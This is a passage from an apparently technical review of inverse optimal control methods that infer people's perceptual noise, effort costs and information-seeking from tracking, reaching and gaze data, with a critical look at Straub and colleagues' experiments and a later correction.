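This result is surprising because motor noise should be easy to estimate in that situation. It is the difference between the recorded movement and the movement the known action would have produced without noise. Fifty trajectories of 50 time steps contain 2,450 such differences, which should be enough to estimate the size of the noise to within about 2%. The baseline must therefore have had another problem, perhaps in its implementation or in the search for the best parameters.

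The test with true actions weakens the case that the new method is many times more accurate than MCE in general. The new method's own errors are better evidence that it works, and the test doesn't affect them. Straub and colleagues also had no obvious alternative to compare with, since they say no earlier method could handle all the features of these tasks.

### Where the approximation breaks down

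A single Gaussian can't represent a belief with several peaks. For example, a train passenger might know only that they have stopped at one of two stations. Straub and colleagues expect their method to be inaccurate in such cases and suggest using particles, which are a large set of weighted guesses that can cluster in several places at once.

*Inverse Particle Filter* (2024) develops this idea for a different problem, in which a radar's target tries to infer the radar's estimate of its position. The method doesn't require tangents or Gaussian noise, and under mild conditions its estimate converges to that of the best possible inverse filter. But it infers only beliefs, so inferring costs would also require a model of how an agent acts on a belief with several peaks. The particles would also make the computed likelihood slightly random, and therefore harder to maximise using gradients.

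The method also depends on iterative LQG being able to solve the agent's problem. Linear approximations are inaccurate around sudden events, such as a hand hitting a table, because the dynamics change abruptly on contact. In principle, the observer could use another planning method with a differentiable policy, but Straub and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether linearising such a policy gives accurate estimates. In *Inverse Normative Modeling of Continuous Perception and Action*, Straub (2025) expects the nonlinear extension to make more detailed models of the body usable. However, these tests used an arm with only two joints, so they offer little evidence about how the method would perform with a whole limb and its muscles.

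The observer must also supply formulas for the dynamics, the senses and the noise. The method can estimate a few missing numbers in those formulas. If the dynamics are completely unknown, Straub and colleagues recommend a model-free approach, which learns from behaviour without such formulas.

As with the 2021 method, many unknown parameters are likely to cause trouble, partly because they make the search harder. Even with four unknown parameters, the researchers restarted the optimiser 50 times to reduce the risk of settling on a local maximum of the likelihood.

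## Can poor perception be told apart from reluctance to act?

In the mouse tracker, an observer can tell the two apart by looking at how much the cursor jitters as well as how far it lags behind the dot. Lag alone isn't enough, because noisy vision and a high effort weight slow the cursor in exactly the same way. The observer usually also has to assume that the person knows how good their own eyesight is.

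### Two agents with the same lag

Suppose for now that the person's hand is perfectly steady. In each frame, they blend a new reading into their belief about the dot, then close part of the gap they perceive:

$$b_t = (1-K)\,b_{t-1} + K y_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = (1-L)\,q_t + L\,b_t.$$

Here $b_t$ already includes the reading from frame $t$, which makes everything happen one frame earlier than in the filter equation used so far. The sensory noise averages out to zero. If $z^{-1}$ stands for a delay of one frame, the cursor's average response to the dot is therefore

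$$\frac{KL\,z^{-1}}{\big[1-(1-K)z^{-1}\big]\big[1-(1-L)z^{-1}\big]}.$$

Swapping $K$ and $L$ leaves this formula unchanged, so an observer who studies only average movement can find the values of the two gains but can't tell which is the filter gain and which is the controller gain.

Agent A sees well and dislikes effort, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c = 4$. The earlier formulas give it gains of $K = 0.618$ and $L = 0.390$. Agent B sees poorly and minds effort less, with $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $c = 1$, so $K = 0.390$ and $L = 0.618$. If the dot jumps by one unit and stays there, both cursors move on average to 0.241, 0.481 and 0.662 over the next three frames, and their average positions continue to match after that.

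### What the jitter adds

The observer knows where the dot was, so they can subtract the average response from the recording and look at what is left. With a steady hand, this jitter comes entirely from sensory noise. Writing $\alpha = 1-K$ and $\beta = 1-L$, its variance is

$$\sigma^2 K^2 L^2\, \frac{1+\alpha\beta}{(1-\alpha\beta)(1-\alpha^2)(1-\beta^2)},$$

which is $0.174\,\sigma^2$ for both agents. The variance is therefore 0.174 for A and 0.697 for B.

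Suppose the observer has a recording of A. The average response gives the two gains, 0.618 and 0.390, but not which is which, and the jitter gives $\sigma^2 = 1$. An optimal agent with that much sensory noise has $K = 0.618$, so $L$ must be 0.390, which means an effort weight of 4.

Telling A from B takes very little data. If A produced the recording, each frame adds 0.32 on average to the log-likelihood ratio of A to B, so after 20 frames the recording is typically almost 600 times as probable under A as under B.

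An observer who knows the sensory noise doesn't need the jitter. This is one advantage of treating only the costs as unknown, as Schultheis and colleagues did. But a wrong value for the noise leads to a wrong cost. Someone who wrongly took A's sensory variance to be 4 would match the average response perfectly but conclude that the effort weight was 1.

When noise is signal-dependent, average movement carries information about it. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (2022) points out that the controller gain then depends on the noise parameters, so an observer needs them even to predict the average path. The observer still has to look at variability, because caution about noisy movements slows the cursor much as a higher effort weight does. The paper therefore looks for parameters that reproduce both the mean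 and the covariance of the recorded movement.

### Leaving out effort

An observer whose model has no effort cost has to attribute all of the lag to perception. On average, A's belief trails the dot by $1/K - 1 = 0.62$ frames, and its cursor trails the belief by another $1/L - 1 = 1.56$ frames, not counting the one-frame delay that every agent has. Attributing all 2.18 frames to the filter gives $1/K = 3.18$. Since $\sigma^2 = P^2 - P$ and $P = 1/K$, the observer infers a sensory variance of 6.9 instead of 1 and overestimates $\sigma$ by a factor of 2.6.

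Straub and Rothkopf (2022) tested for this mistake with four models of tracking, each of which includes the one before it as a special case:

| Model | What it adds | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | treats the cursor as the person's belief | $\sigma$ |
| Optimal actor | motor noise and a blurred view of the cursor | $\sigma$, $\sigma_m$, $\sigma_p$ |
| Bounded actor | a cost of effort | the same and $c$ |
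| Subjective actor | possibly mistaken ideas about how the dot moves | the same and $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_v$ |

The parameter $\sigma_p$ is the noise in the person's view of the cursor. The last two parameters describe the random changes the person expects in the dot's position and velocity.

They drew 20 combinations of effort weight and motor noise. For each, they simulated 50 trials of 500 frames with the bounded actor and another 50 with the subjective actor. They then fitted all four models to each dataset. The bounded and subjective actors gave estimates of $\sigma$ scattered around the true value, and whichever of the two had generated the data was more accurate. The two models without an effort cost overestimated $\sigma$, and the Kalman filter, which also lacks motor noise, overestimated it more.

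In every case, the model that had generated the data scored best on a measure of predictive accuracy that accounts for each model's flexibility. An observer who doesn't know whether a person minds effort could therefore fit several models and compare them, at least when one of the candidates is right. But all the simulations used $\sigma = 6$ and $\sigma_p = 1$, so they are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size in people with different eyesight.

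The fitted effort weight $c$ also depends on how the observer defines an action. Straub and Rothkopf explained to a reviewer that they fixed how far one unit of action moves the cursor because any other choice would only rescale $c$. For example, halving that distance and dividing $c$ by four leaves the behaviour unchanged.

### An agent that misjudges its own eyesight

The jitter separated A from B because an optimal agent's filter gain depends on its real sensory noise. But a person can be wrong about their own eyesight. Agent C has $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c = 1$, but believes that $\sigma^2 = 4$, so it uses $K = 0.390$ and $L = 0.618$. C has the same sensory noise as A, with A's two gains swapped. Its average response and jitter are therefore identical to A's, and no amount of recording will distinguish an agent that dislikes effort from one that overestimates its sensory noise.

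An unsteady hand makes A and C distinguishable. The person sees the cursor exactly, so they notice a slip of the hand without filtering, and only $L$ determines how quickly they correct it. A removes 39% of a slip in each frame and C removes 62%. The part of the cursor's deviation that comes from motor noise therefore has a correlation between successive frames of 0.61 for A and 0.38 for C.

However, the observer sees the effects of both kinds of noise added together, and normally has to infer how large each one is. Let $r_t$ be the cursor's total deviation from its average path. From the equations for the belief and the cursor,

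$$\big[1-(1-K)z^{-1}\big]\big[1-(1-L)z^{-1}\big]\,r_{t+1} = KL\sigma\,\eta_t + \sigma_m\big[\varepsilon_t - (1-K)\,\varepsilon_{t-1}\big].$$

The left side doesn't change when the gains are swapped. The right side is Gaussian noise with two measurable properties, its variance and its covariance from one frame to the next:

$$\sigma^2K^2L^2 + \sigma_m^2\big[1+(1-K)^2\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\sigma_m^2(1-K).$$

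If two agents have the same pair of gains, in either order, and agree on these two numbers, their recordings follow the same distribution. Give A and C a motor variance of 0.25. A new agent, D, can then match A exactly:

| Agent | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma_m^2$ | $c$ | $K$ | $L$ | Variance of $r$ | Correlation of $r$ between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.618 | 0.390 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
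| C | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.618 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| D | 2.23 | 0.157 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.618 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Like C, D believes that its sensory variance is 4. An observer who assumes that agents know their own noise can rule D out, because D uses a filter gain of 0.39, while the best gain for its actual sensory variance of 2.23 is 0.48. Without that assumption, the observer has to measure one of the noises separately. C has no such double, because an agent with C's gains swapped would need a negative sensory variance to match it.

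Vanwijk and Kok (1977), in *Theoretic aspects of the identification of the parameters in the optimal control model*, reached a similar conclusion about models of human operators. They kept the basic structure, in which a filter feeds a controller, but did not require either to be optimal. Without that requirement, the statistics of the operator's inputs and outputs were not enough to tell sensory noise from motor noise.

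A reviewer of the 2022 tracking paper raised a related worry. Infinitely many combinations of sensory noise and expected dot movement give the same filter gain, so the reviewer questioned whether anyone could infer a person's sensory noise when that person's expectations might be wrong. Straub and Rothkopf replied that sensory noise, unlike expectations, also makes the readings vary. This is correct for the tracker with a steady hand, but fixing $\sigma^2$ from the jitter still leaves two of the infinitely many candidates, one for each order of the gains.

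They also reran their simulations with the subjective actor and recovered all six of its parameters accurately on average. The cursor in their model is blurred, so the person has to filter their view of the cursor as well as the dot. This extra noise may determine the order of the gains. Averages over 200 sets of parameters could still hide a few cases with two good solutions.

The 2023 tests by Straub and colleagues don't address this problem, although the paper's title says that the method disentangles perceptual uncertainty from behavioural costs. The simulated agents all knew their own noise levels. The tests are good evidence that the method can separate A from B, but they included no agents like C or D.

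### Changing how well the person can see

An experimenter can largely avoid this problem by making the dot fainter in some trials. Suppose this quadruples the sensory variance. A's filter gain falls from 0.618 to 0.390, while its controller gain stays at 0.390. If C still believes its sensory variance is four times the true value, its filter gain falls from 0.390 to 0.221, while its controller gain stays at 0.618. The gain that doesn't change must be $L$, so average movement is enough to tell the agents apart, and the observer doesn't have to assume that they know their own sensory variance.

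The observer has to assume that the effort weight is the same in both conditions. This assumption could fail when the dot is very faint because, as Straub and Rothkopf suggest, people may give up tracking a dot they can still see.

The same idea helps to separate effort from *prior beliefs*, which are what a person expects before they look. Suppose someone throws beanbags at targets and lands 20% short on average. They may expect targets to be close. If their prior is a bell curve centred on zero distance, with four times the variance of their sensory noise, their best guess is 80% of the distance they see. Or they may have no such expectation but dislike effort, and minimise the squared error plus 0.25 times the square of the throw distance. Their best throw is then the distance they see divided by 1.25, which is also 80%. At this noise level, the throws have the same average and variability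 in both cases. If the sensory variance quadruples, a person with the prior throws only 50% of the distance they see, while a person who dislikes effort still throws 80%.

In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) tested this design in simulation. They trained a neural network to approximate the best action for any setting of a person's beliefs, noise and costs, which made it fast to infer those settings from behaviour. With 45 trials at each of two noise levels, they could estimate both the centre of the prior and the effort cost with good precision. With all 90 trials at either level alone, the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated, so using two noise levels helped even without more data.

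*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) gives a theory of when such designs work. It covers tasks in which a person reports a single quantity, such as the angle of a bar, and the cost of an error is its size raised to some power $p$. When the noise is small and the same in every trial, a change in the prior can exactly offset a change in $p$. For example, multiplying the prior at each angle by the precision with which the person senses that angle cancels the effect of raising $p$ from 2 to 6. With several noise levels, researchers can usually recover both the prior and the cost. In the paper's simulations, going from one noise level to four often helped more than doubling the number of trials did.

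The same result appeared in existing data from people who reproduced the angle of a striped pattern shown for between 20 milliseconds and a second. With 2,000 trials at one duration, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst values of $p$ generally differed by less than 5. With the same number of trials split between two durations, the difference could exceed 20.

Hahn and colleagues also prove that symmetric motor noise doesn't prevent the observer from recovering the rest of the model, and that with enough trials the observer can separate motor noise from sensory noise. These results are compatible with Vanwijk and Kok's because Hahn and colleagues assume that people combine their prior and their readings optimally, an assumption Vanwijk and Kok had dropped.

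In some models, no number of noise levels helps. Such models are rare among all possible ones, but one of them is common in research on judgements of time and distance. In this model, sensory errors grow in proportion to the quantity being judged, and the logarithm of the quantity has a bell-shaped prior. Changing $p$ shifts the person's best answer in proportion to their remaining uncertainty. Moving the centre of the prior also shifts the answer in proportion to that uncertainty, so the two effects can't be told apart by varying the noise.

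Straub, Niehues and colleagues used this same model and could still separate the prior from the cost, because their cost penalised effort, and an effort cost shrinks every response by the same factor however noisy the senses are. To find out how heavily a person weighs large errors, Hahn and colleagues suggest instead changing the range of stimuli so that the person learns a different prior.

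## Can seeking information be told apart from liking the place where it is found?

Someone tracking a dot with a mouse can't do much about poor eyesight except keep looking, but a walker can go somewhere with a better view. Acting to observe the state more accurately is called *active sensing*. *Active learning* means acting to learn how the world works, as when a driver taps the brakes on an empty road to find out how slippery it is. Both create a new problem for anyone inferring the agent's costs, because a person who keeps walking over to the window may want to see what is happening outside or may just like sitting in the sun.

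Researchers call actions *epistemic* if they inform the agent and *pragmatic* if they serve its goal. Glancing at a clock is almost purely epistemic, but many actions are both. Someone lost on a moor who heads for a church tower near their hotel gets closer to bed and also learns where they are. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced a theory of such actions in 1960. He called it *dual control* because the controller has to use the same signals to steer a system and to learn about it. Bayer and colleagues study systems that separate these two functions, with one control that moves the state and another that affects only the measurements, for example by triggering a reading.

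### What information is worth

An agent can seek information without valuing it for its own sake. Wei (2024) explains in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that the best policy in a POMDP makes a detour whenever the information gained is expected to reduce later costs by more than the detour adds. Wei measures the value of information by comparing this policy with one that plans as though it will never learn anything from future observations. An agent following the second policy would not walk to a light to gain information, and neither would one using the simpler version of iterative LQG, which plans as though it will see everything.

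*Active inference*, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, instead gives the agent an explicit bonus for observations that change its beliefs. Wei shows that this bonus helps make up for what a planner loses by ignoring future observations. But it can also distract the agent into collecting information at the expense of its task. An observer who sees a detour to a light therefore has at least three explanations to consider. The agent may need the information for its task, value information for its own sake, or like the light. Straub and colleagues tested whether their method can distinguish needing the information from liking the light.

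### The light-dark task

Platt and colleagues devised the light-dark task in 2010 for research on planning. In Straub and colleagues' version, an agent moves around a flat room and gets noisy readings of its own position. The noise grows with the agent's horizontal distance from a light at position 5:

$$y_t = x_t + \sigma\,|x_{t,1} - 5|\, w_t,$$

where $x_{t,1}$ is the horizontal coordinate. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a reading is typically off by 0.2 in each direction at one unit from the light, and by 1 at five units. The agent's movements are noisy too, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the action. It has 50 time steps to reach a target $p$ in the dark part of the room, and it minimises the expected value of

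$$(x_T - p)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left[ \tfrac{1}{2} u_t^2 + c\,(x_{t,1} - 5)^2 \right].$$

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises effort. The third, which isn't in the original task, makes the light attractive in itself, and $c$ sets how attractive. (In the mouse tracker, $c$ was the weight on effort.) An agent with $c = 0$ doesn't care about the light itself, but may still go there first to find out its own position.

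For the main run, Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $c = 0$, using the version of iterative LQG that plans with its expected uncertainty. The agent went to the light and then to the target. Their method recovered the target and estimated $\sigma$ and $c$ close to their true values, so it correctly attributed the detour to uncertainty. The MCE baseline also found the target, but its estimates implied that the agent liked being on the lit side of the room.

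The baseline assumes an agent that sees perfectly, and such an agent has no reason to go to the light unless it likes it there, so the baseline could hardly have reached any other conclusion. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an observer who leaves out perception will misread a detour. It is weaker evidence of how well the new method distinguishes between the two explanations, because the main run used only one setting of the parameters. Straub and colleagues thank an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version for suggesting that the method couldn't infer information-seeking behaviour, which may be why they ran the experiment.

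### Same detour, different reasons

A simpler task shows what evidence could separate the two explanations. A walker starts five metres west of a light, at the same distance from it as their target. They know how far away the light is, but have no idea how far north or south they are. They walk to within $a$ metres of the light, take a single reading of their north–south position with noise of standard deviation $\sigma a$, and use it to find the target. The detour costs $k(5-a)^2$ in effort. If the walker likes the light, stopping short of it costs another $ca^2$. The expected total is

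$$\sigma^2 a^2 + c\,a^2 + k(5-a)^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad a = \frac{5k}{\sigma^2 + c + k}.$$

The stopping point depends only on the sum $\sigma^2 + c$, so an observer who knows only how close the walker went can't tell poor eyesight from a liking for the light. The observer can tell them apart by also measuring how far the walker misses the target, because the standard deviation of the misses is $\sigma a$. If two walkers stop at the same place but one sees worse, their misses will have different spreads.

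As in the mouse tracker, this works only if people know how well they see. The table adds a worrier, who has the same eyesight as the light-lover but thinks it is twice as bad as it is. The effort weight $k$ is 0.01 throughout.

| | Seeker | Light-lover | Worrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True $\sigma$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Believed $\sigma$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Liking for the light, $c$ | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
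| Stops at | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Typical miss | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Stops at, with the noise doubled | 0.29 m | 0.63 m | 0.29 m |
| Stops at, if told their position | 5.00 m | 1.25 m | 5.00 m |

Under the original conditions, the worrier and the light-lover behave identically, so an observer who assumes that everyone knows how noisy they are will conclude that the worrier likes the light.

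### A hundred more agents

A larger test in the paper's appendix complicates the result of the main run. Straub and colleagues drew 100 sets of parameters, with $\sigma$ and $c$ both between 0.01 and 1, and simulated 50 trajectories for each. Only the new method recovered $\sigma$, and did so fairly accurately. The baseline located the target more accurately than the new method, whose estimates were more scattered. The two methods estimated $c$ about equally well.

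The result for $c$ is surprising, since in the main run the baseline wrongly inferred a liking for the light. The range of $c$ probably explains it. None of the 100 agents had $c = 0$, and even the smallest value, 0.01, made the light very attractive, because distance from the light adds to the cost at every step while missing the target adds to it only once. An agent that spent all 49 steps five units from the light would incur a cost of $0.01 \times 25 \times 49 = 12.25$, as much as for missing the target by 3.5 units. For most of these agents, liking the light may therefore have outweighed the need for information, in which case an observer who ignored that need would still have estimated $c$ reasonably well.

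In another simulation in the appendix, adding a liking for the light hardly changed the path of an agent that already planned for its uncertainty. In the walker example, the seeker, with $\sigma = 0.2$, stops one metre from the light, and a liking of $c = 0.01$ brings them only 17 centimetres closer. The same liking brings a walker with perfect eyesight from 5 metres away to 2.5. When an agent already has a good reason to go to the light, another reason has little effect, so the average path contains little evidence about $c$. The observer has to estimate $\sigma$ from the variability, work out how large a detour that $\sigma$ justifies, and attribute the rest to liking.

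The evidence that the method separates the two causes is therefore stronger for $\sigma$ than for $c$. The method recovered $\sigma$ across a wide range of agents, all of which also liked the light. But only the agent in the main run had no liking for the light, so these tests don't show how often the method would infer a liking that isn't there. A better test would use many agents with $c = 0$ and different values of $\sigma$.

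The observer also needs the right model of planning to attribute behaviour correctly. Someone who plans further ahead than iterative LQG may make a larger or smaller detour for the same $\sigma$, and the observer would wrongly attribute the difference to $c$. Straub and colleagues call their result a first step towards distinguishing epistemic from pragmatic actions.

### Changing what the light is good for

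Each simulated agent had one light in one place and one value of $\sigma$. An experimenter could learn more by observing the same agent under several conditions.

If the light is moved from the right-hand side of the room to the left, someone who needs information will follow it, but someone who just prefers the right-hand side will not. Someone who likes the light itself will also follow it, so moving the light can't separate that liking from a need for information.

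To tell the walkers' motives apart, the experimenter has to change how useful the light is. When the noise is doubled, the seeker and the worrier come within 29 centimetres of the light, while the light-lover stops 63 centimetres away. This distinguishes the light-lover from the worrier, which neither their original paths nor their original misses could do. Telling the walkers exactly where they are distinguishes the light-lover even more clearly, because only the light-lover will still make a detour.

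A person who values information for its own sake would also stay put after learning their position, because the light would give them no new information. To identify this person, the experimenter could keep the position uncertain but make accuracy unimportant, for example by using a target as long as the room. The seeker would then have no use for a reading, but the person who values information for its own sake would still want one. All these tests assume that the person's preferences stay the same between conditions and that the person reconsiders the detour each time, although someone who has already gone to the light a hundred times may keep going out of habit.

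### Finding out how the world works

Straub and colleagues mention active learning alongside active sensing in their abstract, but all their experiments use agents that already know how their world works. In principle, their general likelihood could cover active learning if the observer treats the unknown property as an extra hidden state that never changes. Suppose a person is using an unfamiliar mouse and doesn't know its sensitivity $g$. The cursor then follows

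$$q_{t+1} = q_t + g_t u_t + \sigma_m \varepsilon_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = g_t.$$

The experimenter's computer sets $g$, so the observer knows it, while the person has only a belief about it. The observer can then use belief tracking to estimate what the person thinks $g$ is and where they think the dot is.

If the person can see the cursor exactly, every movement is a small experiment. A movement of size $u$ changes the variance of their belief about the sensitivity from $P_g$ to $P_g'$, where

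$$\frac{1}{P_g'} = \frac{1}{P_g} + \frac{u^2}{\sigma_m^2}.$$

When $P_g$ and $\sigma_m^2$ are both 0.25, a movement of 1 halves the variance to 0.125, and a movement of 2 reduces it to 0.05. The person learns nothing by keeping still, so they may begin with a few large sweeps that do not help the tracking. An observer whose model leaves out the uncertainty about $g$ would have to attribute these sweeps to random choice or to a low penalty on effort.

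But adding $g$ to the state would probably not be enough to reproduce the sweeps. Iterative LQG replaces the product $g_t u_t$ with its tangent around the planned movement, which removes the effect of movement size on how much the agent learns. The model agent would therefore never move in order to learn, even though it would learn from the movements it made for other reasons. To explain deliberate experiments, the observer would need to model an agent that plans over its own future beliefs.

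### Where drivers look

Gaze is easier to interpret than walking because eye movements change what a driver sees without directly moving the car, and a camera can record them.

The difficulty is computational, because a driver's uncertainty about the car depends on their whole gaze history. If they can look at either the road or a screen in each of 187 video frames, there are about $2 \times 10^{56}$ possible histories. *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modeling Human Attention Switching* (Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by assuming that a look at the road reveals the car's state perfectly. The driver's uncertainty then depends only on the number of frames since they last looked at the road, so the observer can solve the maximum causal entropy (MCE) problem exactly.

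In *I See What You See*, Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2017) extended this model to infer both what drivers want and how well they see. They collected four hours of driving data from 17 people on a public motorway at 80 to 110 kilometres an hour. All the drivers had attended at least two safety trainings. Cruise control handled the speed, so they only had to stay in lane. In some periods they also typed 30 digits while reading them from a head-up display, the instrument panel or the navigation screen.

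In the model, looking at the required display has a constant value, and every switch of gaze has a cost. This value plays the same role as $c$ in the light-dark task, since it makes a place attractive regardless of what the driver learns there about the lane. The noise in the driver's view of the lane depends on where they are looking, and looking at the road is valuable because it allows better steering.

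Schmitt and colleagues measured the mismatch between predicted and observed lengths of glances away from the road, where zero is a perfect match. A regression that predicted actions directly scored 0.64. An MCE model scored 0.55 when the researchers assumed that drivers see nothing of the lane while looking at a display, and 0.25 when they inferred what drivers see together with the costs. Under the first assumption, the model predicted that drivers would look back at the road sooner than they did, mainly from the head-up display and the instrument panel, presumably because real drivers still see some of the road out of the corner of an eye. Inferring what drivers see didn't improve predictions of where the car went, possibly because sensors measure lane position imprecisely and drivers also react to neighbouring traffic.

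Schmitt and colleagues could not estimate the noise in a driver's view while looking at the road, because the search diverged instead of settling on a best value. Departures from the ideal steering could come from misjudging the car's position, from random choice, or from both, so they had to fix this noise in advance. They chose a level at which a driver's 96% confidence interval for the car's position in its lane would be 0.3 metres. They could estimate the noise for the displays because the drivers' uncertainty grew during each glance away, while the random choice in the model did not. By glancing away, the drivers in effect varied their own viewing conditions, as an experimenter might by making a dot fainter.

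Better predictions don't prove that the inferred eyesight is correct, since nobody separately measured what the drivers could see. The observer also had an easier task than in the light-dark experiment, because both gaze and steering were recorded.

### The price of attention

When an agent gathers information through discrete tests, the observer may also know what the agent observed. For example, medical records can show both the tests a doctor ordered and their results. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) uses such records to infer how an agent weighs accuracy, missed deadlines and the cost of tests. Several combinations of weights almost always fit the same behaviour, so the method estimates a distribution over them. It can also compare strategies, such as choosing the test that best serves the final decision or the one that yields the most information, which offers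 a way to check whether an agent seeks information for its own sake. The paper's worked examples use simulated data.

Another approach, from economics, needs neither the agent's observations nor a model of its senses. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) considers an agent that chooses how carefully to look, incurs a cost for that attention, and then acts on what it sees. The observer records the true state and the agent's action in at least two settings with different rewards. If the agent is optimal, no other action would have had a higher average reward given what its choice reveals about the state, and no reassignment of attention between settings would have increased its total reward. *Revealed preference* methods turn these conditions into inequalities and find every cost of attention that satisfies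 them.

Suppose a person sorts photographs into two equally common categories. They get 70% right when a correct answer earns 1 point and 90% right when it earns 3. Let $z_1$ and $z_3$ be what the attention costs them per photograph, in points. If they chose well in both settings, then

$$0.7 - z_1 \ge 0.9 - z_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2.7 - z_3 \ge 2.1 - z_1.$$

The extra attention therefore costs between 0.2 and 0.6 points. If the person had been more careful with the low-value photographs than with the high-value ones, no cost of attention could have explained the behaviour, so the observer would know the model was wrong.

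More settings add more inequalities. If the person also gets 80% right for 2 points, the range narrows to between 0.3 and 0.5. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) adds that if one level of attention has zero cost, the observer can put absolute bounds on the costs of the other levels, not just on the differences between costs.

Krishnamurthy applies the same reasoning to searching. The best place to look next is the one with the highest value of

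$$\frac{\text{chance that the target is there} \times \text{chance of spotting it if so}}{\text{cost of looking there}}.$$

Someone may keep returning to a place because they expect to find the target there, can see well there, or incur little cost by looking there. An observer who knows where the target was likely to be, and how often the person looked in each place under different search costs, can narrow down those costs without knowing the order of the looks.

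These methods make weaker assumptions but produce a range of costs instead of a single estimate. The basic theory assumes enough trials to know the frequency of every action exactly, and it covers a single decision, or a series of looks that ends in one, but not continuous movement. With only one setting, any cost of attention fits the behaviour. In the photograph example the observer knew the rewards, but if both the rewards and the cost of attention are unknown, Krishnamurthy warns that the test loses its power. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes and has no cost of attention satisfies every inequality, whatever it does. Requiring the inequalities to hold by a margin rules out this trivial answer, but the observer has to choose the margin.

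## What has the method shown about people and animals?

Straub and colleagues tested their 2023 nonlinear method only on simulated agents. The findings about real behaviour come from its two linear predecessors, mostly from the 2022 tracking study by Straub and Rothkopf. They fitted their four models only to recordings that other groups had published. One set of recordings came with a separate measurement of the same people's eyesight, so an inferred parameter could be checked against something outside the model.

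### Two measurements of the same eyes

Bonnen and colleagues published these recordings in 2015. Three people used a mouse to keep a small red cursor on a blurry blob that moved at random against a background of visual noise. The blob came in six widths, which gave six levels of contrast. They also did a *forced-choice* task with the same blobs, in which they compared the blob's position in two successive displays. This task measures perceptual uncertainty without tracking.

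Straub and Rothkopf fitted the same four models as in their simulations: the Kalman filter, which explains behaviour by perception alone, the optimal actor, the bounded actor, and the subjective actor, which allows for motor noise, effort and mistaken beliefs. For each person, they estimated the perceptual noise $\sigma$ separately at each of the six contrasts, but used one effort weight and one level of motor noise for all of them. Varying the contrast helps to separate perceptual noise from unwillingness to make an effort, provided that people try equally hard at every contrast.

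The estimates of $\sigma$ from both the Kalman filter and the subjective actor correlated with the forced-choice values at above 0.88 for each person. This test is easy to pass, because there were only six contrasts and almost any measure of how badly someone tracks would rise as the blob became harder to see. The size of the estimates is a harder test, and the published figures for it changed. The table shows how many times larger the tracking estimates were, on average, than the forced-choice values.

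| | Kalman filter | Subjective actor |
|---|---|---|
| Five higher contrasts, as published in 2022 | 1.73 | 1.20 |
| Five higher contrasts, corrected | 3.46 | 2.39 |
| Lowest contrast, as published in 2022 | 2.93 | 2.20 |
| Lowest contrast, corrected | 5.87 | 4.40 |

The original figures were wrong because of a coding error. Someone comparing two displays has two noisy readings, and if each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Researchers therefore divide the forced-choice estimate by $\sqrt{2}$ to get the uncertainty of a single reading. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, reported that their code had multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$ instead. This doubled every forced-choice value and halved every factor in the comparison. The error didn't affect the tracking estimates.

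### Does a factor of 2.4 still count as measuring perception?

Straub and Rothkopf said that the correction did not qualitatively change their conclusions. That is true of the comparison between models, since the subjective actor's estimates are still about 31% lower than the Kalman filter's. It is harder to accept for their claim to measure perception. At the five higher contrasts, the Kalman filter's estimates exceed the forced-choice value, and the subjective actor model removed 73% of that excess in the original figures but 43% in the corrected ones.

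Tracking gives estimates of a person's typical perceptual error, $\sigma$, that rise and fall with those from forced choice but are about 2.4 times as large. Chance can't explain a gap this large, given how precisely the method recovered $\sigma$ from two minutes of simulated tracking. Since the gap didn't appear in simulated data, Straub and Rothkopf concluded that real people must be doing something that the models leave out, at least at the lowest contrast. The abstract of the corrected article still describes the method as recovering perceptual thresholds, and Straub wrote in his 2025 thesis that the estimates align with classical measurements.

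Straub and Rothkopf's main defence, written during peer review, before they found the error, is that traditional tests of perception also disagree with each other. In theory, people should be 1.41 times as sensitive in a forced-choice task as in an equivalent yes-or-no task. Straub and Rothkopf had cited one study that found a ratio of 2.1 and another that found 1.15, which are about 1.5 and 0.8 times the predicted value. Their own average discrepancy, which at the time was 1.36 across all six contrasts, looked ordinary by comparison.

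A reviewer objected that both studies were about hearing, and that disagreement between other tasks is weak evidence about this one. Straub and Rothkopf removed the numbers but kept the general argument that attention, memory and mistaken beliefs affect every such task. The corrected average across the six contrasts is about 2.7, so the numbers would no longer have supported their argument.

The general argument is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously explain why the tracking estimate is higher than the forced-choice one. In a forced-choice task, a person has to remember the first display while looking at the second. If memory adds noise, the forced-choice value already overestimates the noise in the person's eyesight, and tracking overestimates it by even more than the table suggests.

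The comparison also depends on converting the tracking model's $\sigma$, which describes a single frame at 60 frames a second, to match forced-choice displays that lasted 15 frames. Straub and Rothkopf assumed that people combine the frames ideally, which reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.9. If errors in successive frames are correlated, combining them reduces the noise by less. The reviewer had also noted that the original figure of 1.73 for the Kalman filter agreed with Bonnen and colleagues' analysis, which found a gap of about two after similar adjustments. The corrected figure of 3.46 doesn't agree with it, so the two groups may have treated the two displays differently.

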